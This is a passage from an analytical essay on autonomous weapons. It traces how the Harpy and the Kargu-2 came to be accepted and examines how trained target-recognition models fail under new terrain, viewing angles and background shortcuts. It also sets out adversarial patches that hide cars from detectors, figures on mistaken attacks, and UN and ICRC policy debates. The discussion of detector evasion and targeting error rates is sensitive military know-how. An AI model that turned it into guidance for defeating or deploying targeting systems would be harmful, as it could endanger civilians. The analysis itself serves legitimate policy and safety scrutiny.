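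Anti-personnel mines are hard to explain if use alone creates a lasting standard. Armies bought and laid them for generations, which is true of few other weapons that strike without a person's decision. But a mine reacts to anyone who steps on it and can stay active for years, and its victims are often civilians. None of the four reasons for acceptance applies to such mines. States first restricted them and then, in a 1997 treaty, banned them for its members, and decades of use did not prevent this. The history does support Bode and Watts in one respect, because the scrutiny came long after the mines were in use.

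### What open sources can show

In March 2021 a UN panel of experts appeared to say that forces affiliated with the Libyan government had used the Kargu-2, a small Turkish loitering munition, to attack militias without human supervision a year earlier. Its manufacturer, STM, replied that an operator fully performs its missions. But Bode and Watts point out that STM had previously advertised "both autonomous and manual modes". A company has reason to advertise autonomy to customers and to deny it after a controversial attack, so neither of STM's statements establishes what happened in Libya.

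Open sources are even weaker evidence of motive. A brochure can show that a weapon has an autonomous mode, and a video can show that somebody used it, but neither shows why an official approved it. Officials may have discussed the Harpy's lack of an operator at length in meetings whose records remain secret. The catalogue also covers weapons that companies developed and often sold. To test whether concern about human control affected decisions, researchers would also need to examine designs that armed forces refused or abandoned, such as LOCAAS, though the surviving documents don't establish why they did so.

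The ICRC and Bode and Watts cite much of the same military practice to make different points. The ICRC stresses that most armed forces have kept autonomous weapons within limits, which it wants to turn into law. Bode and Watts stress the weapons that have exceeded those limits. Both want a treaty, and Bode and Watts also want to preserve one part of current practice, a person's direct assessment of each target. The two sources disagree mainly about how far to trust armed forces to restrain themselves when no rule requires it.

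### What "accepted" means

Writers who call the Harpy an accepted weapon may mean that it is lawful, that countries have bought it, that other governments tolerate it, or that nobody has challenged it. The evidence for these claims varies widely.

The most certain claim is that countries have bought the weapon, since Watts and Bode list five users. The purchases show that these governments found it useful, but buyers are not impartial judges of whether it leaves people enough control.

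There is also fairly good evidence that other governments tolerate these weapons. The United States did not complain about the lack of human control in its dispute with Israel over China's Harpys. But it had spent a decade developing Tacit Rainbow for the same job, so it was unlikely to object to the principle, and its silence is weak evidence of what other states thought.

Whether the Harpy is lawful depends partly on how crews use it. The ICRC does not regard all autonomous weapons as unlawful under existing law, but it considers a weapon inherently indiscriminate if users cannot understand or predict what it will do, as may happen with opaque software. The Harpy's users can read which signals in its stored library it will attack, so the library is not opaque in that sense. But an attack could still be unlawful if the crew knew that civil radars in the area might match those signals, or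 didn't know whether they would.

The claim that nobody has challenged the Harpy is the weakest. Sharkey objected to the Harpy itself, and states have made broader objections that would also apply to it. In 2022 a group of 70 states told the UN General Assembly's disarmament committee that people must exercise appropriate control, judgement and involvement when using weapons. A government that holds this view need not single out an Israeli product, and may have diplomatic reasons not to.

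Courts are even less likely to have reviewed the weapon's legality. A case would need an identified strike, someone harmed by it, and evidence of who or what selected the target. No publicly recorded strike is known to have involved a Harpy choosing its own target radar.

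## How learned target recognition works and fails

To build learned target recognition, designers supply a computer program with thousands of labelled images, and a training procedure adjusts the program until its outputs match the labels. The finished model may recognise a half-hidden tank that no engineer could have described in a table of measurements. However, while engineers can print out the list of radar signals that a Harpy will attack, nobody can list in advance everything that a trained model will accept as a target.

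### From labelled images to a decision

*ATRNet-STAR* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes how early programs for recognising vehicles in radar images used features that engineers had chosen, such as a vehicle's geometry and the way its parts scatter radio waves. With a neural network, engineers choose the training images and the model's general structure, and the training procedure sets the rest.

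An image-recognition neural network is a long chain of simple calculations that starts with the brightness of each pixel. Each stage multiplies the numbers from the previous stage by adjustable weights, adds the results and applies a simple rule, such as replacing negative numbers with zero. The last stage produces one score for each class of object. ConvNeXt-Small, a mid-sized image network, has about 50 million weights, so reading them one by one would explain very little.

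Suppose the classes are tank, lorry and bus, and an image gets scores of 4, 2.5 and 0.5. The usual final step turns each score z into a share by dividing e^z by the sum of e^z over all the classes, which gives 80%, 18% and 2%. If the image is labelled "lorry", the training procedure measures the error as −ln(0.18), or about 1.7, where a perfect answer would give zero. It then works out how the error would change if each weight changed slightly, and moves every weight a small step in the direction that reduces the error. For this image, the step raises the lorry's score and lowers the tank's. The procedure repeats this for thousands of images, usually many times.

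If tanks in the training images always stand on grass and lorries on tarmac, this procedure can fit the weights to the grass instead of the vehicles. The shares also have to add up to 100%, even for an object that belongs to none of the classes. A tractor might get 80% for "tank" because it looks even less like a lorry or a bus. Engineers can add an "other" class, but training fits it only to the examples they have collected.

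### Setting the threshold

The weapon usually treats an object as a target if the object's score for a target class exceeds a threshold. As in older seekers, raising the threshold reduces mistaken attacks but increases missed targets.

In a made-up example, similar-looking civilian vehicles score an average of 0 and real targets score an average of 2. Both sets of scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.

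| Threshold | Real targets recognised | Civilian vehicles mistaken for targets | Mistakes among 80 civilian vehicles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 84% | 16% | 12.7 |
| 2 | 50% | 2.3% | 1.8 |
| 3 | 16% | 0.13% | 0.1 |

No threshold does well in both columns, because the two sets of scores overlap. A better model would move them further apart.

The scores can also shift when the weapon moves to a new place. Suppose local lorries look more like the target, so their scores average 1 instead of 0. With the threshold still at 2, the model would mistake 16% of them for the target instead of 2.3%, or about 13 in 80 instead of two. Nothing in the weapon's settings would reveal the change.

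### New terrain and new angles

Much of the public research on recognising military vehicles uses synthetic aperture radar, in which a moving aircraft combines many echoes into a detailed picture of the ground. The standard test is MSTAR, a set of images of ten vehicles that the US military collected in the 1990s. Networks trained on 3,671 images taken at 17 degrees below the horizontal now correctly identify about 99% of the 3,203 test images, which were taken at 15 degrees.

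The conditions are easy because the two angles are almost the same, each vehicle sits in the middle of its picture, and most of the public images come from one grassy site. Liu and colleagues, mostly from China's National University of Defense Technology, built a harder dataset called ATRNet-STAR by flying a radar on a drone over 40 types of civilian vehicle. They varied the terrain, the angle and the radar settings, then tested ten networks on classifying the vehicles, a task where random guessing would score 2.5%.

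| What differed between training and test | Best accuracy of any network |
|---|---|
| Nothing systematic | 96.4% |
| Radar frequency band | 89.2% |
| Polarisation (the orientation of the radio waves) | 84.6% |
| Downward angle: trained at 15°, tested at 30° to 60° | 43.1% |
| Terrain: trained on open ground, tested in urban, factory and wooded areas | 33.6% |
| Side of the vehicle facing the radar | 29.0% |

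Different networks led in different rows, so a designer who had to pick one would do worse than the table suggests. SARATR-X, which had the top score in the first row, fell to 19.5% on new terrain. The first row's scores are also somewhat inflated, because Liu and colleagues split those images at random between training and test, so nearly identical pictures of the same vehicle could appear in both.

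More training data at a few angles does not necessarily make a network accurate at the angles in between. Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, trained networks on the same image set with a fixed number of pictures and varied only the downward angles. Average accuracy was 57% when the nearest training angle was 15 degrees away, 39% at 30 degrees and 26% at 45 degrees. Spreading the same number of pictures over more angles did not help. Accuracy at a 15-degree gap ranged from 37% to 73%, and steep views were the hardest.

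The weapon's viewing angle is usually known, so Shaya suggests passing the decision to an analyst whenever the nearest training images are too far from that angle. The analyst could make the decision over an operator link. Without a link, the weapon could only hold back its attack, and a diving weapon passes through many angles in a few seconds.

There is less evidence on vehicle variants. MSTAR includes three versions each of the BMP-2, a Soviet infantry fighting vehicle, and the T-72 tank. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026) notes that these versions differ only slightly, in fittings such as side skirts, and that vehicles in real operations may differ significantly from the computer models used to make training images. In Ukraine, crews have welded cages and improvised armour to their tanks, which changes the outline far more than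 a side skirt does.

These tests may exaggerate the problem for a weapon that doesn't need to know the exact type of vehicle. In *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025), networks trained on simulated images misidentified 20.4% of real T-72 images as the older T-62. Treating the two tanks as a single class brought overall accuracy to 92%. A seeker will rarely cause a mistaken attack by confusing two kinds of enemy tank, but it may by confusing a tank with a lorry. ATRNet-STAR contains only civilian vehicles, so tests on it can't measure how often networks confuse tanks with lorries.

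Radar images also differ from the video that most small attack drones use, so the percentages are weak evidence of how any particular weapon would perform. But a camera's view of a vehicle also changes with angle and terrain, and training fits a network's weights to video in the same way.

### How much of the score comes from the background

Shaya also tested whether networks need the vehicle in the image. Shaya trained and tested one set of networks on whole images, another on images with the vehicle blanked out, and a third on images with most of the vehicle's surroundings removed.

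| Test | Whole image | Vehicle blanked out | Vehicle only | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR | 99.1% | 73.3% | 98.5% | 10% |
| ATRNet-STAR, same terrain as in training | 90.8% | 63.3% | 87.3% | 2.5% |
| ATRNet-STAR, new terrain | 22.8% | 6.9% | 30.8% | 2.5% |

A network could identify the correct MSTAR vehicle nearly three-quarters of the time from a thin frame of the surrounding ground, probably because the training and test images of each vehicle show the same patch of ground. This result comes from a single-author preprint, but it is more credible because researchers have known about the shared ground since 2004.

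The networks in the middle column never had a vehicle to learn from, so that column shows how much information the background contains, but not how much of it an ordinary network uses. A 2021 experiment by Belloni and colleagues, which Shaya cites, gives more direct evidence of that use. They trained a network on whole MSTAR images, then removed the background from the test images. Accuracy fell from 98% to 33%, though some of that fall may come from the unfamiliar look of the edited pictures.

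*Discovering and Explaining the Non-Causality of Deep Learning in SAR ATR* (2023) likewise found that networks overfit to the background. Tests on MSTAR normally don't reveal the problem because the test images contain the same link between vehicle and background. That link doesn't hold on new terrain, where Shaya's networks did eight percentage points better without the background than with it.

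Those eight points are a small part of the 74 that accuracy on whole images lost between familiar and new terrain. Even with most of the background removed, accuracy fell from 95% to 31%, so much of the loss must come from the vehicle's own image. Completely solving the background problem would still leave a seeker that failed badly among buildings. Liu and colleagues point out that buildings and trees can block a vehicle from the radar or add their own echoes to the vehicle's.

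Training on more radar images did not solve the problem either. SARATR-X was pretrained on about 180,000 radar images before Shaya adapted it to these vehicles. It scored 79.2% on MSTAR images with the vehicle blanked out, higher than the network in the table, but only 16.8% on whole images from new terrain.

Networks don't always depend so heavily on the background. In *Quantum-Inspired Robust and Scalable SAR Object Classification* (2026), researchers trained a model on MSTAR images in which each class of vehicle had its own artificial background pattern. The model scored 99.3% on test images with the same patterns and 92.7% on images without them, so it had used the patterns but had evidently also learned a good deal about the vehicles.

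### Vehicles missing from the training images

No armed force can photograph every vehicle from every angle. Shaya imitated such gaps by training the network on pictures of 30 vehicle types at the test angle and ten others only at a different angle.

| Angle gap for the ten missing types | Accuracy when no type had images at the test angle | Accuracy on the missing types when the other 30 did | Missing types labelled as one of the 30 |
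|---|---|---|---|
| 15° | 71% | 69% | 26% |
| 30° | 41% | 29% | 69% |
| 45° | 22% | 9% | 90% |

Adding pictures from a new angle for only 30 vehicle types made the model worse at recognising the types not pictured from that angle. Training had apparently linked the general look of the new angle to those 30 types. An army with excellent pictures of enemy launchers but few of local lorries could create the same imbalance, and its model might then label lorries as launchers. This is an inference, since the experiment involved no military vehicles.

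Shaya calls these errors confident misidentifications, but the results include only the highest-scoring class, not its score. A strict score threshold might reject some of these errors.

Engineers can also add a novelty alarm, which flags images unlike the training data. Rainey, Hausmann and colleagues (2025) tested one for the US Navy and Air Force in *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data*. Their alarm measured how far each image lay from the training images in the network's internal representation. It flagged every photograph of a household object and every image of pure noise, all of which were unrelated to the task.

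The alarm was much less useful for vehicles. The researchers studied four networks closely on real radar images taken at about 30 degrees, well above the training angles. The alarm flagged between 82% and 96% of the images for all four, but one network identified 81% of the vehicles correctly and another only 26%. Across 50 networks, the share of images that passed the alarm had almost no relation to accuracy at that angle. The alarm carried some information at familiar angles, where the four networks did better on the real images that passed.

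A weapon that held its fire at every alarm would have rejected most of the images at the new angle, including many it would have classified correctly. It would be safer, but a commander who needed it to work at that angle would probably want the alarm made less sensitive.

### Patterns that hide a vehicle

An enemy can try to mislead a trained detector. Woo and Lee (2026), in *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection*, tested printed patterns designed to make a detector miss cars seen from above. They filmed three cars from about 40 metres up beside a street and from a drone at about 60 metres over a car park, collecting more than 7,000 video frames. With the patterns in place, the detector's average confidence that a car was present fell to between 20% and 75% of its normal level, depending on the pattern, the car and the light.

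A lower score hides a car from the detector only if it falls below the detection threshold. If the usual score is 0.9 and the threshold is 0.5, a fall to 20% of the usual score gives 0.18 and the detector misses the car, while a fall to 75% gives 0.68 and the detector still finds it.

The conditions favoured the patterns. Woo and Lee designed them with full access to the weights of the detector, YOLOv3, which dates from 2018. An enemy would seldom have that access unless it captured a weapon intact. Part of the effect may also come from covering something up. In computer simulations, one type of designed pattern cut the detector's average precision, a combined measure of missed and false detections, from 56% to 6%, while a random pattern in the same place cut it to 20%.

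These patterns made the detector miss cars but did not make it mistake other objects for cars. Missed detections can still lead to a mistaken attack, because a searching munition that passes over its real target flies on and encounters more civilian vehicles, as in the search model for LOCAAS.

### What a test score leaves out

Engineers normally test a model on images held back from training. Rainey and colleagues warn that doing well on this test doesn't guarantee good performance in practice, because the held-back images are statistically the same as the training images, unlike images from the field.

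In one experiment, researchers trained 50 copies of the same network on the same simulated images, changing only the random starting weights. On real images, the copies scored between 70% and 87% at familiar angles, and between 10.5% and 95.6% at a new angle of about 30 degrees. Two copies that scored 80% and 81% at familiar angles scored 68% and 45% respectively at the new one. A buyer comparing the two by their ordinary test results would have chosen the copy that did worse at the new angle.

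The test at the new angle used only 114 images of two vehicle types, so the exact highest and lowest scores are not very reliable. But the small sample alone can't explain a spread of 85 points, because every network classified the same images.

A high test score can also mislead because tests and battlefields contain different mixtures of objects. Every image in the standard MSTAR test shows one of ten known vehicles, whereas nearly everything on a road is something else. Suppose a seeker recognises a launcher 90% of the time and mistakes 1% of similar lorries for it. If it examined one launcher and 80 such lorries, it would on average raise 0.9 correct alarms and 0.8 false ones. It would classify about 99% of the vehicles correctly, but only 53% of its alarms would be right.

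To match the low risk of the radar hunter in the LOCAAS comparison, the seeker would have to mistake no more than one lorry in 5,000 for a target. To be 95% confident that it met this standard, testers would need to try it on about 15,000 independent lorries without a mistake. If the true rate were one in 5,000, the probability of no mistakes in n lorries would be (1 − 1/5,000)^n, which falls to 5% at about n = 15,000. Thousands of pictures of the same ten lorries would not be enough, because a seeker that misidentifies a lorry in one picture is likely to misidentify it in others.

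The images of the 15,000 lorries would also have to come from the place where commanders meant to use the weapon, in the right season and from the right angles. Armed forces can collect such images over their own territory. They may have only satellite pictures or reconnaissance video of an enemy's territory, and traffic there can change once a war starts.

### One model in many weapons

If every weapon in a salvo carries the same recognition model, two weapons that receive the same image will classify it the same way. Their errors are therefore correlated, like those of identical seekers in the search model for LOCAAS.

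Suppose ten weapons each pass one civilian lorry, and each has a 5% chance of mistaking it for a target. The expected number of mistaken attacks is 0.5, whether or not the errors are linked. If the errors are independent, there is a 40% chance of at least one mistake and almost no chance of ten mistakes. If they are all caused by one condition, such as fresh snow that appears on 5% of days, there is a 95% chance of no mistakes and a 5% chance that all ten weapons attack lorries.

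Shared errors therefore produce long periods without accidents, followed by several at once. A commander who has seen twenty attacks without a mistake in summer may have learned very little about how the weapon will perform in snow. If the first weapon in a salvo makes a mistake, an operator can stop the others only if those weapons have a link and there is enough time.

Missiles with the same emitter library also make the same errors. If the stored limits match a particular airport radar, every missile will accept it as a target. An engineer who learns of the radar's signal can find the matching library entry and narrow it. To correct a trained model, engineers have to find the error by testing, add suitable images, retrain the model, and check that the new weights haven't introduced a different error.

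A manufacturer could put differently trained models into the weapons of one salvo. The results from Rainey and colleagues suggest that this would vary some of the models' errors, since changing only the starting weights produced very different scores at the new angle. But some of the models would be poor, and no one would know which. Errors that come from the training images would also remain. Shaya ran each test three times with different random starts, and the background effect and the mislabelling of missing vehicles appeared every time.

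### What is in service

Some weapons in use contain trained models, but open sources seldom show what those models control. Bode and Watts (2023) found references to artificial intelligence for only two of the 24 loitering munitions they studied, the Russian Lancet-3 and the Turkish Kargu-2. Several drones have appeared since that count. In *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research* (2024), Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues complain that governments and manufacturers are often vague about what their targeting systems can do and whether anyone has used the autonomous modes.

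Human control depends mainly on whether the model chooses the target or only tracks one that a person has chosen. A tracking model can still drift to another vehicle, as a Javelin's seeker can, but a person has looked at the original target. A model that searches has to distinguish the target from everything else in its view, so terrain and vehicles missing from its training data matter much more than they do for tracking.

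| Weapon | What the maker claims | Does the model choose the target? |
|---|---|---|
| Spice 250 | It finds an assigned type of target after release | Partly: the crew assigns a target, and the model picks the object that fits |
| Lancet | It can find and hit a set target by itself | Probably not: it seems to keep hold of a target that a person chose |
| HX-2 | It can search for, re-identify and engage targets without a link | Unclear: re-identifying means keeping hold, but searching may mean choosing |
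| Kargu-2 | It has autonomous and manual modes | Disputed |

The Spice 250 is a glide bomb with a camera, made by the Israeli company Rafael. In 2019 Rafael announced that it had added target recognition based on deep learning, the training of large neural networks. According to Rafael, the pilot selects a type of target and assigns a target to each bomb. The bomb flies to the area, where its software finds the target, and then homes on it either by itself or with a person in the loop. In autonomous mode, the bomb resembles an AMRAAM that locks on after launch, except that its seeker compares what it detects with a learned class of objects. Rafael has not published an error rate, and no independent test of this mode appears to be public. The announcement is good evidence that Rafael offers the feature, but it provides little evidence of how well the feature works or whether an air force has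 used it.

There is more outside evidence about the Lancet, because Russia has used it heavily in Ukraine and Ukrainian forces have recovered wreckage. Simmons-Edler and colleagues report that it tracks targets autonomously using an Nvidia Jetson TX2, a small computer designed to run neural networks. They also cite Ukraine's former commander-in-chief, Valerii Zaluzhnyi, who described the Lancet as particularly difficult to defend against. The computer could run a trained model, but its presence doesn't establish which tasks the software uses it for. Russian units have often used a separate reconnaissance drone to find the target first, which suggests that people usually choose the target. The maker, ZALA, advertised more autonomy than this when it introduced the weapon in 2019, and later versions may have come closer to that claim.

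In December 2024 the German company Helsing announced the HX-2, a 12-kilogram attack drone with a range of up to 100 kilometres. Helsing says the drone can search for, re-identify and engage targets without a continuous data connection, and that a person stays in or on the loop for all critical decisions. Both claims can be true if the operator picks the target while the link works and the drone only has to find it again after jamming cuts the link. But if the drone can begin a search and attack something new after losing the link, nobody could intervene, which would contradict the second claim. In early 2025 Helsing said it would build 6,000 of the drones for Ukraine, but the order doesn't show how the drone selects targets or how often it is wrong.

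The Kargu-2 is the best-known case because of the UN panel's report on Libya. The report, published in March (United Nations, 2021), described such weapons as programmed to attack without a data connection to the operator, a capability it called "fire, forget and find". The word "find" implies that the weapon would choose its target, but STM later said that an operator fully performs the missions.

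The panel had fairly good grounds for saying the Kargu-2 was in Libya. Its table of arms embargo violations lists the weapon as a transfer the panel identified on 27 May 2020, and names Turkey as responsible. The same table lists a Harpy, identified that April. Both entries concern the supply of the weapons, not their use.

The panel described what the weapons could do and reported that forces used them against retreating fighters, but it did not say whether a person chose the target in each attack. It did not document a particular strike in which a Kargu-2 selected its own target, or identify anyone killed that way. Some later writers have gone further. Simmons-Edler and colleagues call the Kargu-2 one of the foremost systems able to target particular people by facial recognition and note that it was used in Libya, but they rely on earlier publications and add no new evidence from the battlefield.

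## Whether the case for older seekers covers learned recognition

States had four reasons to accept older seekers: a person chose the target, the weapon reacted only to a narrow and stable target profile, it searched a small area for a short time, and its targets were military objectives by nature. How many of these reasons still hold for a weapon with a trained model depends largely on what the model does. It may be used to track a tank that a gunner has already selected, or to search a whole district for anything that resembles a tank.

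### What training changes in each reason

If a gunner has chosen a particular tank, that choice is the same whether the missile tracks the tank with stored images or a neural network. The method matters when people choose a class of target instead of a particular object. If a crew assigns the class "launcher" to a trained model, they choose only the label, and the training images determine which objects the seeker treats as launchers.

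Learned recognition most weakens the claim that a seeker has a narrow, stable target profile. Users can find out how narrow a trained model's profile is only by testing it, and the result can change with the surroundings. A radar signal matches its library entry equally well over desert and forest, but the networks that Liu and colleagues tested misidentified most vehicles on new terrain. Radar libraries are a flattering example of older seekers, though. LOCAAS compared shapes with a library, and the US Air Force never published how often it mistook a lorry for a launcher. A Harpoon locked on to the freighter *Jagvivek* and hit it.

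Limits on area and time reduce the number of objects any seeker encounters. If the seeker uses a trained model, the limits may also have to make up for an error rate that nobody has measured where the weapon is used. Armed forces may be reluctant to set tight limits, since part of the appeal of learned recognition is that it might let a weapon search busy places where older seekers failed.

A tank is a military object whatever software recognises it. But the Harpy's sensor also limited what the weapon could attack, because a seeker that responds only to radar transmissions can't home in on buses or people. With a camera and a neural network, engineers can train the same network to recognise tanks, delivery vans or people by changing the training images, so a software update can remove a restriction to military objects.

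### Five uses of a trained model

| Use | A person chose the target | Narrow, stable profile | Small area, short time | Military by nature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Holding a target locked before launch | Holds | Hardly needed | Holds | Not needed, since a person judged the target |
| Finding a chosen target again after link denial | Holds if the weapon finds the same object | Matters more as the gap grows | Holds for a short gap | Helps if the operator chose a tank or radar |
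| Searching for air-defence radars and launchers | Fails | Holds for signals in a library, unproven for silent launchers | Only if users set tight limits | Holds |
| Searching for vehicles | Fails, unless a person chose a specific group | Unproven | Only if users set tight limits | Holds for tanks, fails for lorries |
| Searching for people | Fails | Fails | Only if users set tight limits, and a person's status can change within seconds | Fails |

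The case for the Javelin applies almost unchanged to a missile with a trained tracker. The trained tracker may be better at following a vehicle through smoke, because engineers can train it on smoky images. It can still switch to a similar vehicle that passes close by, but engineers can test for that fault by filming vehicles as they cross, without sampling all the traffic in a country.

Finding a target again is harder to classify. Sari divides the duty to verify a target into gathering information, assessing its reliability, deciding whether the object is a lawful target, and individuation, which means establishing which object the attack will strike. An operator who picks a lorry from live video can do all of this before the link fails. The drone then has to repeat only the individuation, by checking that it has found the same lorry. If it picks a different one, nobody has considered whether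 that lorry is a lawful target.

The chance of a mistaken attack depends heavily on the size of the gap. Suppose an operator picks a vehicle from a scout drone's video, and the attack drone loses its link two kilometres away, before its own camera has found the vehicle. At 150 kilometres per hour, the drone arrives in 48 seconds. A vehicle moving at 10 metres per second could by then be anywhere in a circle of about 0.7 square kilometres. Assume there are 0.5 similar vehicles per square kilometre and the seeker recognises the right one 90% of the time. The search model for LOCAAS then gives only about a 2% chance of a mistaken attack, even if the seeker accepts 10% of the wrong vehicles.

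If the link fails 20 kilometres away, the circle grows to 72 square kilometres and the chance rises to about 76%. The operator chose a target in both cases, but over the longer distance the drone is in effect searching for vehicles. Designers could prevent this by making the drone abandon its attack if it hasn't found the target within a set time.

For transmitting radars, a library of signals is still the more predictable method. A trained model is more useful against a launcher that transmits nothing. The launcher will still be a military object when the weapon arrives, but users need to know whether the model will mistake a crane lorry for a launcher. Using both sensors can reduce that risk. If the weapon first detects the battery's radar and then uses its camera only within a few hundred metres of the source, it will pass far fewer lorries than in an open search.

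Searching for tanks is easier to defend than searching for lorries. If there is doubt about whether an object normally used by civilians is serving the enemy, Additional Protocol I presumes that it is not. A model that recognises a lorry by its shape provides almost no evidence of whether it is serving the enemy, even if it identifies the make correctly. Civilians don't normally use tanks, but the weapon may still mistake something else for one. The ICRC considers an attack indiscriminate if users activate an autonomous weapon against a type of military vehicle, such as a troop carrier, where they could reasonably expect civilian vehicles to trigger it. A short search over an armoured column that a commander has found in open country is close to the accepted use of sensor-fuzed shells.

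Only one of the four reasons supports a search for people, which is that users could limit its area and duration. Even perfect recognition of soldiers would not be enough, because a soldier who surrenders or is too badly wounded to fight becomes protected from attack. The ICRC points out that a soldier putting down a rifle may look to a sensor much like one about to raise it. States also have no agreed signal for surrender. According to the ICRC, some, including France and Belgium, treat a white flag as surrender, while others, including Canada and the United States, treat it as a request to talk.

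A civilian's protection from attack can depend on intent, which a camera can't record. The ICRC explains that someone who steals weapons from a base to sell them keeps that protection, while someone who steals them to help the enemy can become a lawful target during the theft. The time a munition spends in the air adds to the difficulty. Bode and Watts report that loitering munitions designed for use against people can fly for between 15 minutes and six hours, with ranges of 5 to 50 kilometres.

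### The effect of an unknown error rate

The LOCAAS search model shows how much depends on the chance that the weapon mistakes a false object for its target, which users of a trained model may not know. Only that chance changes here. As before, the weapon searches 160 square kilometres with 0.5 false objects per square kilometre and recognises its real target 90% of the time.

| Chance of mistaking one false object | Attacks the real target | Attacks something else | Largest area that keeps mistaken attacks to 5% |
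|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 86% | 4% | 188 km² |
| 1% | 62% | 34% | 19 km² |
| 10% | 11% | 89% | 1.9 km² |

Many commanders might accept the weapon at a rate of 0.1%, but at 10% it would almost always attack the wrong vehicle. If a planner thought all three rates equally likely, the average chance of a mistaken attack would be about 42%, which would not describe any of the three cases well.

Testing can narrow the range of possible error rates. If a seeker classified about 3,000 different civilian vehicles without a mistake, that would show with 95% confidence that its error rate is 0.1% or less, but only in places with similar traffic. A rate measured near a test range may be ten or a hundred times too low for a city with different lorries.

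A commander who doesn't know the true rate could assume the worst of the three, 10%, and restrict the search to just under two square kilometres, as the last column shows. That would be reasonable for a drone looking for a tank seen a minute ago, but useless for hunting launchers across a province. It would also give no protection if the true rate were worse than 10%.

These figures support both sides of the debate. A trained seeker that lowered the error rate from 1% to 0.1% would cut mistaken attacks from 34% to 4%, the sort of improvement its supporters expect.

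### The case for extending acceptance

Work argues that AI will reduce mistakes like the misidentifications in Afghanistan. His other example is the USS *Vincennes*, an American cruiser that shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, killing all 290 people on board. Work says the commanders made the mistake because they had too much to take in while dealing with aircraft and gunboats at once. He thinks software that combined and processed the data better might have prevented it.

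Both examples show that people make terrible mistakes, but not how often a trained seeker would make them. People made most of the identifications in Afghanistan, including most of the wrong ones. A fair comparison would need the error rate per decision for people and for software in similar scenes. The *Vincennes* example also supports helping the crew to understand what is in front of them, but it doesn't show that a missile should choose its own target after launch.

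Work's full argument is more cautious than its main claim. He says AI can improve discrimination "in certain domains", naming air defence and air combat, where there are fewer kinds of object than on a road. He also warns commanders not to expect too much from AI, because it is still brittle in unexpected circumstances.

The US government has made a broader case at the UN. In 2018, the United States' *Humanitarian benefits of emerging technologies* used existing military practice to identify ways such technologies could reduce harm to civilians. The United States' *Agenda item 5(d)* (2020) suggested that the experts compile examples. It listed munitions that destroy or deactivate themselves, better awareness of civilians, better estimates of an attack's effects, less need to fire immediately in self-defence, and automated identification, selection and engagement of targets. Only the last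 requires a machine to take over the choice of target, so the others could save lives even if a person chose every target.

In a 2024 submission to the UN Secretary-General, the United States said that states had used weapons able to select and engage targets for decades "without legal controversy". Its examples were the Aegis warship defence system, Patriot, and homing weapons that lock on after launch. It warned that new restrictions could hold back "smart" weapons and favour "dumb" ones that put civilians at greater risk.

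The accuracy of guided weapons gives this argument some support, but that record mostly concerns weapons that strike a target a person chose. It is good evidence that a trained system can track a chosen target, but weak evidence that it can find the right one itself. The weapons cited as examples can also attack the wrong target. Patriots fired on friendly aircraft in 2003, and a missile that locks on after launch depends on its users to keep other objects out of the area where its seeker looks for a target.

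Whether a restriction would push commanders towards worse weapons depends on what they would do instead. If jamming has stopped their drones, they might shell a village to destroy one tank, and a drone that could find the tank by itself would probably be less harmful. But they might instead wait or send a wire-guided drone. A searching drone can also hit the wrong target anywhere in its search area, while a shell that misses lands near a point someone chose.

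The error rate matters even under the American position. The United States, Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and Britain proposed draft articles requiring anyone who relies on an autonomous function to act in good faith and with due diligence. Whether such reliance is lawful may depend on the function's expected performance, the alternatives and the urgency of the situation. A commander who has no idea how a seeker performs over a particular city can hardly meet that test. The *US Commentaries on the Guiding Principles* (2020) also treats engaging specific targets that the operator did not know about at activation as a separate use of autonomy, so evidence from other uses does not necessarily apply to it.

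No public study compares mistaken attacks by a trained seeker with those by an older seeker or a human operator on the same mission. Armed forces may have made such comparisons in secret. The claim that learned recognition spares civilians is plausible for some tasks, but it remains unproven until someone publishes such a comparison.

### Using a model as a second check

Designers can keep the older seeker to choose targets and add a trained model that can only reject what the seeker has accepted.

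The older seeker in the middle row of the table mistakes 1% of false objects for targets. Suppose we add a trained camera check that rejects nine in ten of these mistakes, but also one in ten real targets. Over 160 square kilometres, the chance of a mistaken attack falls from 34% to about 5%. The chance of attacking the real target rises from 62% to 78%, even though the check rejects some real targets, because the munition is less likely to destroy itself on a lorry before it reaches the launcher.

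The benefit would be smaller if the same objects caused errors in both sensors. A lorry carrying a long pipe, for example, may resemble a launcher to both a laser and a camera. The check could also make a mistaken attack more likely by rejecting real targets, since a munition that flies past a real launcher goes on to meet more lorries. In the worst case, where the check rejects every real target and passes every false one, the chance of a mistaken attack rises to 55%. This is still lower than the 89% for a weapon whose only seeker has an error rate of 10%.

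A check could be especially useful on a radar-hunting weapon. The Harpy's library can't show whether a radar stands beside a house, but a model trained to recognise buildings could make the weapon break off its attack when it detects one. Engineers would still have to test how often the model missed a building, and people could be there even if the picture showed no house.

An air force that trusted the camera could change this arrangement by widening the library to accept more signals, or by letting the camera start attacks when no signal matched. The hardware would be the same, so an outside observer could not easily tell whether the camera only checked targets or could also choose them.

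### Limiting the targets

In August 2026, before the last session of the UN experts, the ICRC's *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) proposed two additions to the draft text. The first would prohibit autonomous weapons that people trigger by their "presence, proximity or contact", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The second would restrict all other autonomous weapons to military objectives by nature. The ICRC's examples of these objectives were missiles, tanks, military radars and warships. Earlier versions of the chair's text, including the December 2025 version, contained the second restriction, but the chair's draft report of July 2026 did not.

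The difficulty of recognising surrender and injury was only one of the ICRC's reasons for treating people separately. In its position paper, the ICRC added that large numbers of such weapons could strike soldiers who were out of the fight and leave no survivors, which might break the ban on denying quarter. It also feared that police would adopt them, although human rights law allows force only when absolutely necessary, and that armed groups or criminals would acquire them. These last two concerns would remain even if the weapons worked perfectly.

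Many others share the ICRC's objection to weapons that target people. That month the UN Secretary-General and the ICRC's president warned in a joint appeal, reported by Al-Monitor (2026), that the world was close to crossing a "moral red line". The campaign group Stop Killer Robots, in *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026), complained that the experts had not addressed such weapons at all and called for their prohibition.

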